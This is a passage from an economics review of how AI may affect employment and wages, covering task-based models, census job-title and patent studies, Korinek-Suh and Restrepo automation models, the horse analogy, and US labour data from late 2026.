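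The formula also shows what happens if AI improves almost everything except hands-on care. Suppose 20% of people work in care and AI makes everybody else ten times as productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, care's share of workers rises to 44%. If this happened within ten years, about 24% of the workforce would have to move into care, slightly more than all the young people who would normally start work in that time. If everybody else became a hundred times as productive, care's share would rise to 71%.

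Imas thinks the growing sector will be wider than care and would include any work whose value depends partly on a person having done it, such as teaching, therapy, hospitality and crafts. Imas calls this the relational sector. The best-off fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the worst-off fifth, and the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, telling bidders that a print was the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44% but that of AI-generated art by only 21%. Imas also cites Starbucks, which cut staff and automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

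The spending figures are the strongest of this evidence, but they compare households that choose from the same range of products, and inventors keep adding to that range. People are vastly richer than they were in the Middle Ages, but they spend almost nothing on live musicians, partly because they now have so much else to buy. People can therefore value human work and still spend a smaller share of their income on it as new products appear. The argument also depends on who receives the income from AI, since a few very rich owners can take only so many lessons and eat only so many dinners. Imas accepts that workers' share of income may fall, and argues only that it will stay substantial.

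In all these cases a sector still needs some labour to produce its output, and both the two-sector formula and Bessen's model assume this. If AI produces a sector's output without any workers, selling more of it creates no jobs in that sector, however elastic the demand. People would have to find work in the remaining sectors, and if none of those needed them either, the formula would give no result.

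## Patents and job titles as evidence of lost and new work

Models of sectors can show where workers go, but not how new jobs such as wind turbine technician arise. Economists who study tasks can account for both machines that completely take over part of a job and inventions that create new work. No government keeps a list of the tasks that people have stopped or started doing, so researchers have tried to reconstruct one for the United States from job titles and patents.

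### Displacement and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. When machines take over a task, labour's share of the income from the product always falls. But automation also makes production cheaper, and if customers buy more as a result, employers need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks bring people back into production, which always raises both labour's share and the demand for labour.

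Suppose making a product takes 100 tasks of equal value, and people do 60 of them, so labour receives 60% of the income. Machines then take over 10 of the 60. Labour's share falls to 50%, and total pay falls unless the value of output grows by at least 20%. If the industry also adds 10 new tasks that only people can do, people do 60 tasks out of 110, and the value of output has to grow by only 10% to keep total pay where it was. Workers fare worst when a machine is barely cheaper than they are, because it takes their tasks and adds almost no output.

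Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this account to American industries and concluded that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, reinstatement had weakened, and productivity had grown more slowly. Their evidence on displacement fits a separate study, *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), which found that industries whose workers' tasks resembled new patents became more productive but paid a smaller share of their income to labour. The evidence on reinstatement is less direct, because Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred new tasks from changes in labour's share and in each industry's mix of occupations rather than counting them. Labour's share can also change for other reasons, such as a shift in bargaining power.

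### Counting new job titles

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks look up each answer in an index of some 30,000 job titles to find the right occupation. When several people give a title that the clerks cannot place, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to find the titles added in each decade. They discarded titles that only reworded existing ones, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already in the index.

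The index is slow to add new kinds of work. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as inventors of aeroplanes in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010, though people had done both jobs for years. As a check, Autor and colleagues searched millions of digitised books for the new titles. A typical title entered the index shortly before or around the time its use in books peaked.

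From these lists they estimated that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 held job titles added after 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

### What the 60% figure does not prove

People who quote the figure often change its meaning. The title of a chart from the investment firm Apollo, *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024), is wrong because the study counted new job titles within occupations. Electricians existed in 1940, but "solar photovoltaic electrician" entered the index in 2018, so that job counts as new work. So do children's orthodontists, although dentistry is very old.

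The number of workers is also an estimate. The Census Bureau does not record how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that an occupation's workers were spread evenly across its titles. If an occupation had a million workers and 40 of its 100 titles were new, they assigned 400,000 workers to new work, even if most people still used the old titles. They could test the assumption for 1940 because the original answers from that census are available. Occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional, so the 60% may be too high.

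The figure also cannot show whether new work made up for lost work. The Census Bureau rarely removes dead titles from the index, so nobody can use it to count the jobs that disappeared. If a country with 100 workers, all employed, lost 70 jobs and gained 45 new ones, it would have 75 jobs, 60% of them new, and a quarter of its workers would be out of work. American employment grew enormously after 1940, but we know that from the total number of jobs, not from this figure. The figure doesn't show who got the new jobs either.

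The share of workers with new titles also took 78 years to reach 60%. If the share with pre-1940 titles shrank at a steady rate, it fell by about 11% of its previous level each decade. This is not evidence that new work would arrive faster if machines took over old work faster. New work does appear to pay better than older work in the same occupation, possibly because it is more specialised.

### New work before and after 1980

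Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles were spread across the pay scale much as existing jobs were, and many were in factories and offices. After 1980, far fewer appeared in middle-paid work. For people with degrees, new professional jobs fully offset this decline. For people without degrees, new low-paid jobs in personal and health services offset most of it. Middle-paid work has therefore shrunk since 1980 both because old jobs disappeared and because fewer new ones appeared.

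To find out why, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with the job titles in the census index, which show what workers produce, and with government descriptions of workers' tasks. Their software turns words into lists of numbers in which related meanings lie close together, so a patent can match a title or task description without using the same words. They called a close match with job titles augmentation, treating it as a sign that the invention improved or widened what the occupation offers. A close match with task descriptions suggested that a machine could do the work, which they called automation. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for nail technicians, and a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counts as automation for laundry workers.

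Occupations with 10% more augmentation gained new titles about 2% faster over a decade. Among occupations with similar augmentation, automation had no clear effect on new titles. Demand also affected how many new titles appeared. Occupations exposed to Chinese imports gained fewer, though they had not lagged in the two decades before the imports arrived. As the population's age mix changed, occupations that benefited from higher spending, including waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses, gained more.

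The two kinds of patent are hard to tell apart. Occupations that had a lot of one usually had a lot of the other, partly because many inventions do both and partly, perhaps, because comparing texts is a blunt method. Even so, the two had opposite effects on employment. To get closer to cause and effect, the economists used breakthrough inventions to predict the patents that followed two decades later. These are the estimated effects on an occupation's employment, per decade, of 10% more exposure:

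| Type of invention | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation | −0.28% | −0.51% |

The estimates for the earlier period are very uncertain, so chance could explain the differences between the columns. A simpler comparison, which does not try to separate cause from effect, is more precise and shows the same pattern. The gain from augmentation fell by nearly two-thirds after 1980, and the loss from automation grew from almost nothing to a clear one. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to settle the matter. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found faster displacement and weaker reinstatement in quite different data, which makes the shift more believable.

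### Matching patents to tasks since 1850

Autor and colleagues could count new work but not lost work. Liu and colleagues have the opposite strength. They measured which occupations shrank as technology approached their tasks, and they did so over a much longer period. (Bryan Seegmiller worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

Official descriptions of American jobs begin in 1939. To cover earlier decades, and to be consistent in later ones, Liu and colleagues asked a language model with web search to list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. It returned about 14 tasks per occupation. They also had a language model summarise each patent, converted the summaries and tasks into numbers, and counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two were among the closest 5% of pairs. A task's exposure in a decade is the share of that decade's patents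 to which it was exposed.

They then calculated two figures for each occupation. If it has n tasks with exposures e₁ to eₙ, its average exposure is m = Σe/n, and the concentration of its exposure is Σ(e − m)²/n. Suppose two occupations have four tasks each. In the first, every task has an exposure of 2%, while in the second, one task has 8% and the others have zero. Both average 2%, but concentration is 0 in the first and 12 in the second. Workers in the second occupation can leave the exposed task to the machine and spend their time on the other three, but workers in the first have no unexposed task to move to. Automatic switching put telephone operators in this position, whereas software that files expense claims leaves an academic economist with many other tasks.

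The results fit this reasoning. Employment grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade where average exposure was one standard deviation higher. With the average held constant, a one standard deviation increase in concentration was associated with 6 or 7 points more growth. Growth was also faster in all of an industry's occupations when patents were useful to the whole industry, whether or not the patents touched their tasks. Inventors might aim at occupations where workers are scarce, so the economists also predicted patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, and the estimates hardly changed.

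Individual occupations vary widely around these averages. Exposure, concentration and the other factors that Liu and colleagues allowed for explain less than 5% of the differences in growth between occupations over a decade. The measures explain more of the differences between broad groups. Between 1910 and 2020, the occupations with the best-educated workers grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than those with the least educated, and technology accounts for about a third of that gap. It also accounts for nearly half of the faster growth of occupations with many women. Like the comparisons between towns, these figures leave out any effect that technology had on every occupation alike.

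### Hands, heads and people

Employment fell where patents closely matched manual tasks, both before and after the 1960s. Where patents matched cognitive tasks, such as calculating or analysing, employment rose between 1910 and 1970 but fell between 1960 and 2020. Calculating machines seem to have made accountants more useful in the first period, while software took over part of what office workers did in the second. Inventors also shifted towards cognitive tasks. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a short summary of the study, reports that the manual share of patent matches fell from about 88% in 1850 to 60% in 2010, while the cognitive share rose from roughly 8% to 36%.

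For interpersonal tasks, such as persuading and caring, Liu and colleagues found no clear link with employment. They suggest that social skills may offer some protection against technology. The evidence is thin. Even in 2010, only about 5% of matches involved such tasks, so the estimates have wide margins of error, and few inventors had yet tried to automate conversation.

The study also found that higher exposure reduced both the number of new entrants to an occupation and the number of people already in it, with larger losses among older workers. This suggests that occupations do not decline only because young people avoid them. Over ten years, one standard deviation more exposure lowered employment by about 7% among workers who began the decade aged 26 to 45 and by 11% among those aged 46 to 65. For those aged 16 to 25, the fall was about 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. Individual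 earnings records also show larger losses for older workers.

### Where the method is weakest

The results do not hold between 1880 and 1920, when exposure had no detectable effect on employment. Those decades include much of the American move out of farming. One reason is that the census kept changing how it defined occupations. A man who made shoes by hand and a man who tended a shoe machine could have different codes, so a change of method looked like a change of occupation. The 1910 census introduced a more consistent system, and Liu and colleagues based most of their analysis on later years.

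They also offer explanations that do not depend on bad data. Machines of that era may have helped skilled workers as much as they replaced others, railways opened new markets for factory goods, and millions of immigrants were looking for work. If any of these explanations is right, the missing result at least partly reflects real conditions in the period. The records cannot show which explanation is correct.

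The task lists are also least reliable for the early decades. Different language models gave similar results after 1910 and weaker ones before. No official descriptions exist to check the lists against, and the economist William Kerr, in a comment published with the paper, worried that a model trained on modern text might project today's jobs onto the past. The matching can go wrong for farm work even in later decades. The method correctly matched a patent for a modular combine harvester with farm labourers, but it matched the spindle of a cotton-picking machine with textile weavers, although the machine replaced people who picked cotton in fields.

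A second doubt concerns the result most reassuring to workers, that employment held up when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Christina Patterson, another economist who commented on the paper, noticed that the language model lists 10 to 15 tasks for almost any occupation, however simple. When Patterson asked a model about telephone operators in the 1920s, it listed 12 tasks, including plugging in cords and watching lights, most of which were parts of connecting calls. By this measure, automatic switching seems to have affected many tasks slightly, although it eliminated the essential one. Concentrated exposure may then mean only that an invention affected something minor. In that case, employment held up because the core of the job was safe, not because workers moved to other tasks.

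Liu and colleagues replied that a long list gives important tasks extra weight because they appear in several forms, and that weighting tasks by importance made little difference in related work. This partly answers the objection, but the effect of concentration also shrank sharply when they controlled for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation involved. The evidence that average exposure reduces employment is much stronger than the evidence that concentration protects it.

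### A forecast that AI will reverse the pattern

Liu and colleagues used their model to predict how AI will change the demand for occupations over the next decade. They assumed AI can fully take over cognitive tasks that need less than a year of preparation and half take over those that need one to five years. In the model, people keep the cognitive tasks that need more than five years and all manual and interpersonal tasks. This leaves about a third of all tasks exposed to AI. They also assumed the cost of AI will fall by 14% a year, as the cost of computers did from 1984 to 2015, which would cut it by more than three-quarters in ten years.

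In the forecast, demand for the most educated occupations falls by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated. Between 1910 and 2020, technology had raised it by 1.1 points a year. Managers lose 0.59% a year relative to middle-paid manual workers such as drivers, builders and machine operators, while clerks and technicians lose 0.85%. Occupations with many women lose 0.53% a year relative to those with many men. Occupations needing an average amount of education do worst of all, so the forecast does not simply favour less educated workers.

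Michèle Tertilt, an economist who heard the paper presented, was surprised by the result for women, since nursing, teaching and childcare look hard to automate. Dimitris Papanikolaou, one of its authors, answered that the result comes from the many women in clerical and administrative jobs, which makes the forecast mainly about office work.

When the economists replaced their assumption with other researchers' published scores of which tasks generative AI can help with, the direction of the forecast stayed the same, but the predicted loss for highly educated occupations nearly doubled, to 1.21% a year. The direction is therefore more convincing than the size. The size also depends on how easily machines replace people, which Liu and colleagues estimated from the past effects of both average exposure and concentration, so Patterson's doubt about concentration also applies to the forecast.

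The model includes no new tasks, which is a large omission given what Autor and colleagues found, but nobody knows how to fix it. Kerr gives the example of the smartphone. In the mid-2000s, a well-informed observer might have guessed that people would use it for payments and maps, but few would have guessed that its largest effect on work would be ride-sharing. A forecaster can list the tasks a technology may take over, but new work often comes from combining technologies in ways such a list would miss. The forecast also leaves out who will own the AI, so the gap between salaries could narrow while the gap between workers and shareholders widens.

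### The forecast and AI in late 2026

Long preparation no longer seems to protect a task from AI. Diagnosing a difficult illness takes well over five years to learn. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI reported that its system got 83% of very hard published cases right by asking questions and ordering tests, while general physicians with reference materials got 36% right. Research also takes years to learn. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) found that when designing AI experiments and interpreting the results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts from a group of 24 experts.

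AI has done less well at some kinds of expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people in the field. AI may do worse here because a diagnosis or an experiment has a result to check against, whereas the quality of a proposal is partly a matter of opinion. If so, how easily an answer can be checked may be a better guide to what AI can take over than how many years a person needs to learn the work.

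Moving more expert tasks into the exposed group would make the forecast worse for professionals, because it would raise their average exposure and leave them fewer protected tasks to move to. On this point, AI progress strengthens the prediction that demand will shift away from highly educated work, at least where firms adopt what the systems can do.

Manual work is the greater uncertainty. Liu and colleagues treat AI as software that does only cognitive tasks, but Kerr points out that companies are investing heavily in combining it with robots, and says "all bets are off" about which occupations it will then replace. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This trial of one repetitive job tells us little about plumbers or roofers. But Liu and colleagues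 expect production workers to be among those who gain relative to office workers, and their assumption that AI will take over none of those workers' manual tasks for ten years is harder to defend now than when they made it.

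## Models of an economy in which AI can do most work

Liu and colleagues' forecast leaves people with all manual and interpersonal tasks and the hardest cognitive ones. Other economists have modelled an economy in which machines can do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. Their research contains the strongest case against relying on the historical record. Machines made workers scarce and valuable in the two earlier transitions, whereas advanced AI would make the work that people do abundant.

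### Scarce land, then scarce workers

Korinek described this reversal in a December 2025 lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*. Before the Industrial Revolution, land limited output. Populations grew until one more person produced only about as much as that person ate, so wages were low and landowners held the power. Machines then raised output without much more land, but they needed people to run them, and the number of machines grew faster than the population. Korinek credits the resulting scarcity of workers with the roughly twentyfold rise in living standards in rich countries since then. Land's share of British national income more than halved between 1800 and 1860, which fits the part of his account about land.

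Korinek expects workers to stop being scarce if AI can do their work, because an employer who needs more labour could start up another server farm or build another robot. Competition would then push the pay for a job down towards the cost of the machine that could do it. Korinek adds that no economic law makes new technology create jobs, and that it created them for two centuries because people were the scarce input.

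Better technology and more equipment would still raise wages by making workers more productive. Whether wages rise or fall overall depends on how these effects compare with automation's, which is why Korinek turned to a formal model.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, split all work into small tasks and ranked them by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine would need to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computing, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves. People can do any task. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

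Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and let K and L be the amounts of work that the economy's capital and its workers could do. While Φ is below K/(K + L), people do only the tasks that machines cannot, and they earn more than a machine would for the same amount of work. Once Φ reaches K/(K + L), the remaining tasks are too few to occupy everyone, so some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

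Suppose there is ten times as much capital as labour, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and output and the wage are both 1 before any automation. Korinek and Suh's formulas then simplify to Y = 1/(Φ²/10 + (1 − Φ)²) for output and w = Y²(1 − Φ)² for the wage.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
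| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because automation makes the economy richer and production still depends on the tasks that people do. Once about 70% of tasks are automated, workers crowd into so few tasks that the value of an extra worker falls. An economist who had seen only the first 70% would conclude that automation always raises wages. In one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, where tasks are even harder to substitute for one another, total wages start to plunge when about 83% of tasks are automated and fall by about 85%.

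The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but automation also makes investment more profitable, and more machines raise wages again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In the business-as-usual scenario, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year. Output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, faster automation raises wage growth until that share shrinks by 9% a year, halving about every eight years. Wage growth slows if the share shrinks faster than that, and above 18% a year wages fall to the machine's level and stay there. These thresholds come from a simulation and are not estimates for a real economy.

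In two other scenarios, task complexity has an upper limit, which machines reach after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Korinek and Suh took these dates from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Wages rise briefly, then collapse before machines can do everything, with the collapse coming after about three years in the faster case. Output goes on to grow by 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse there too but begin to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

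The prediction therefore depends on whether the tasks people can do have an upper limit. Korinek and Suh think they might, because a human brain has finite computing power. If so, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest.

In Korinek and Suh's model, new kinds of work would not prevent this, because a new job is a new combination of old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what is wanted, writes instructions for an AI system, and reads and judges the result. People did all of these things before chatbots, and a machine that could do each of them could do the new job too. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, by contrast, new tasks bring people back into production. The new job titles in the census cannot settle the disagreement, since most of them appeared when machines could not read, write or judge.

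Nobody can observe the upper limit directly, but AI has moved quickly up the scale of cognitive tasks, as its results in medical diagnosis and AI research show. Actual use is far behind, and generative AI assists only a small part of American work hours. In the model, firms use a machine without this delay, as soon as it can do a task and is worth using.

Investment may also help workers less than the model suggests. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, observes that spending on AI is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing, and that data centres employ very few people for the money spent on them. He therefore expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but not mass unemployment. Korinek and Suh's main model leaves out this crowding out because it has a single pool of capital that can spread over every automated task.

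Limited natural resources could make the outcome worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of the value of output, wages peaked after about ten years. They fell to the machine's level after 25 years, even though the supply of difficult tasks was still endless. Automating research, by contrast, raised returns for everyone in the model, including workers.

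### Restrepo's ceiling on pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power. People can still earn a living because computing power is scarce. A person who does a job frees computing power for something else, and their pay settles at the value of what that computing power can produce.

Suppose a computer needs 10^17 operations a second to do a bookkeeper's work, which is within the range of estimates for a human brain. An hour's work then takes 3.6 × 10^20 operations, which cost $36 if 10^18 operations cost 10 cents. No employer has a reason to pay the bookkeeper more than that, so $36 is the ceiling on their hourly pay. If the price of computing halves, the ceiling falls to $18. If engineers then find a method that needs a tenth as many operations, it falls to $1.80. But if the bookkeeper can also repair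 boilers, and a machine would cost $50 an hour for that work, they can switch trades and earn up to $50 an hour. In Restrepo's model, workers whose pay is at the ceiling do the work that would take a computer the most operations.

Restrepo assumes that the ceiling on wages eventually stops falling, because the computing needed for each task and the value of computing power both settle above zero. The model does not show whether the final wage would cover rent and food. Korinek doubts that cheaper goods would make up for lower pay, because food takes a lot of energy to produce and wages will probably fall faster than energy prices.

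In Restrepo's model, output grows with computing power while wages stay under a ceiling. Labour's share of income cannot exceed H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power that would replace all human work and Q is the computing power the economy has. For four billion workers at 10^17 operations a second each, H is 4 × 10^26. Restrepo puts the world's capacity at about 10^21, using a 2023 estimate. Capacity would have to grow 400,000-fold to equal H, at which point labour could still receive up to half of income. If it grew another hundredfold, labour's share could be at most about 1%.

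Computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace it would match human brains in about 30 years, but this is a poor forecast because firms have since been building data centres on a huge scale and estimates of the brain's computing power vary a hundredfold. Some work also takes far less computation on a computer than in a brain, and Korinek and Suh give arithmetic as the extreme case.

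Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or maintaining infrastructure, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Machines eventually take part in all of it, because the number of people cannot grow as fast as computing power. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or live performance, so people may keep doing some of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation, but the paper describes this only as an intriguing possibility. Pay for supplementary work also stays below the level at which automating it would be profitable.

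Restrepo reaches one more optimistic conclusion, that total wages after advanced AI arrives are at least as high as before. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But "before" here means an economy with no computing power, so the result is compatible with a large fall from today's wages. In the table above, for example, the wage rises from 1.0 to 4.7 and then returns to 1.0. Restrepo also acknowledges that an AI-free zone would need land and energy, and would have to compete for them with the AI economy.

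The path to this outcome could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is the limiting factor, machines take over each person's easiest tasks first, people gradually move to harder ones, and total wages rise. If the limiting factor is knowing how to automate a task, firms automate it as soon as somebody finds out how, and pay falls suddenly for anyone whose last remaining task is automated. The shortages of chips and electricity in 2026 suggest the smoother path, but only for work that still takes a lot of computing.

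Labour's share of income can fall without total pay falling. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled the United States up to 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, but output is about a third higher than it would have been without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that total labour income therefore barely changes, since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. But fewer people share that income, with unemployment reaching nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek and Restrepo both have ties to Anthropic, and Restrepo has been on its economic advisory council since May 2025.

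### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966, according to the LessWrong post *Learning more from horse employment history*, and again in 1983. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) revived the comparison. Railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, but the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, because farms and growing cities needed them for hauling. After cars and tractors spread, the number fell to three million by 1960.

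Other counts differ, partly because some include mules and some cover only farm animals. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, gives 4.3 million horses in 1840, 27.3 million in 1920, and about three million farm horses and mules by 1960. Commonweal gives about 20 million horses in 1915 and 4.5 million in 1959. In each count, the number fell by more than three-quarters in about half a century.

Demand for horses grew for sixty years, but that did not protect them once a machine could do the rest of their work. Many farmers still needed horses until tractors could also work among growing crops.

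One reply is that people can learn new work, while a horse, as Albrecht points out, basically had one job. Albrecht also objects that even if AI can do what humans do, it does not follow that humans become obsolete, which also depends on things like how well AI can currently substitute for people. Both points are reasonable while machines can do only some kinds of work, but they are much weaker against advanced AI, which by definition could also do most of the work that people retrained for.

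Some economists argue that people's endless wants will always create work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject this, because Americans' demand for transport grew enormously without keeping horses in work. Korinek thinks an economy could run without human customers, with machines producing for other machines. People can spend only if they have an income, which may have to come from something other than work.

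Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on people's ability to own things and make decisions. Unlike horses, people can own shares, and they own all the private wealth in capitalist countries, but most people own very little of it. In 2014 the richest 1% held an estimated 48% of the world's wealth. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from an oil fund, which was $1,884 in 2014. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that a government could share the income from robots in the same way.

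Alaskans voted two to one to set up the Alaska Permanent Fund. In a newspaper column reproduced on the blog Afflictor, Leontief joked that horses might have got money out of Congress if they had been able to join a party and vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can also revolt.

These replies are good reasons to expect people to keep an income, but not to expect that anyone would need their labour. Workers' political strength may also depend partly on that need. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in an economy run by advanced AI "we would not be missed". A strike in such an economy would have little force. But most adults in rich countries can already vote, unlike British workers when the factories came.

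### Tasks that machines cannot do

Opponents of the reversal argument expect that machines will remain unable to do some work, and that this work will become more valuable. Korinek accepts that this could happen. If a product takes 100 steps and machines can do 99 of them, the remaining step limits production. Economists call such a step a bottleneck.

In Korinek and Suh's model, with unlimited capital and an elasticity of 0.5, the wage would be 1/(1 − Φ)² times its starting level, where Φ is the share of tasks automated. At 90% automation it would be 100 times as high, and at 99% it would be 10,000 times as high. At 100% it would drop back to its starting level, so workers would lose all of these gains once the last few tasks were automated.

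This is the lagging-sector condition from the theories of structural transformation, applied to single tasks. It gives less protection than the formula suggests, because people try to remove valuable bottlenecks. Korinek estimates that only 10% to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work. If AI did all of that work cheaply, automating the remaining physical work would be very profitable. Firms can also work around a bottleneck, for example by designing products that use less of a scarce material.

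### Work that customers want a person to do

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the strongest reason to expect human work to survive was that people want some things from other people. Spectators go to a match or a play to see what people can do, and regulars at a bar go partly for the company.

Restrepo doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system worked as well as the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He also doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. He assumes that extra computing power can make up for a lack of human touch, so the human touch raises the ceiling on pay but does not remove it.

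Korinek and Suh consider jobs, such as those of priests and judges, that society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, workers stay scarce and wages keep growing. Whether a machine can replace the worker depends on what the customer is paying for. Parents of a sick child mostly want the child to recover, which a better machine could achieve, but a couple who want a particular priest at their wedding cannot get that from a machine.

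Nobody knows how much people would spend on work they prefer humans to do. Imas's experiment with art prints suggests that people will pay extra for human work, but it does not show how much of their income they will spend on it. The recent growth of jobs in health and social care is weak evidence of a preference for human workers, because robots cannot yet do most of that work.

### When automation makes expertise more or less valuable

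Even if people keep some tasks, their pay depends on which ones they keep. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that automation raises the value of the remaining work if it removes the easy parts of a job, and lowers that value if it removes the hard parts.

Suppose a job has four tasks that need 1, 2, 3 and 6 years of training, an average of 3. If a machine takes over the easiest, the average for the other three rises to 3.7, fewer people can do the job, and it pays better. If a machine takes over the hardest, the average falls to 2, more people can do the job, and it pays less. Autor and Thompson (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond Job Displacement* with accounting clerks, who lost simpler tasks, and inventory clerks, who lost more complex ones. Drivers' work changed in the same way as inventory clerks' when satellite navigation made knowing the streets less valuable. More people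 drove for a living, and pay fell.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on American occupations from 1977 to 2018. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, each standard deviation increase in the expertise required by an occupation's remaining work went with an 18% rise in wages and a fall in employment. Where the remaining work came to require less expertise, wages fell and employment grew. Job counts alone would therefore not show the fall in pay.

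The finding offers some hope to workers who could not previously enter well-paid professions, and much less to the people already in them. If AI takes over diagnosis, for example, the rest of a doctor's job may need less training, so more people could do it and it would pay less. But Autor and Thompson's data end before generative AI, and their argument applies only to partial automation, where people still do some of the tasks in each occupation.

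### Robots and the order of automation

Restrepo accounts for physical work by counting robots and energy as part of computing power. Korinek and Suh likewise treat much physical work as a computing problem, because seeing and moving take far more computation than they seem to. Korinek warns in the lecture that this leaves out a delay, because even if AI could control a robot as well as a person controls a body, firms would still have to build a great many robots.

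In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that no robot could sort a bowl of coins as well as a child or clear a table as well as a restaurant worker. They thought people's mental advantages over machines, such as common sense and having useful ideas, might be greater than their physical ones. But the mental advantages have shrunk first. The best recent evidence for humanoid robots at work is still Google DeepMind's trial of one repetitive job at Mercedes-Benz.

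If software stays ahead of robotics, AI may for a time do most purely cognitive work while people do the rest. Suppose purely cognitive work employs 10% to 20% of workers, in line with Korinek's estimate of its share of the economy. If they all moved into other jobs, the number of people in those jobs would rise by 11% to 25%. Electricians and carers could still earn more if demand for their work rose a lot as the economy grew richer, but they would earn less if the newcomers outnumbered the extra jobs. Robots would eventually compete with them too.

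## The labour market since 2022 and forecasts of what comes next

American employment does not yet show the fall in demand for labour that some models of advanced AI predict. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, unemployment is low, but hiring is weak and young people are struggling to enter some of the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### Employment in late 2026

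The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported that US payrolls grew by 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and that unemployment was 4.1%. In November, payrolls shrank by 6,000 and hiring stalled, although unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

Companies attribute few of their job cuts to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman also estimated that construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, though many of those jobs will end when the data centres are built.

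The layoff count could be too high or too low. According to a review of the research by Brookings, a Washington think tank, a chief executive would sooner blame AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. But a firm that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave has no layoffs to report.

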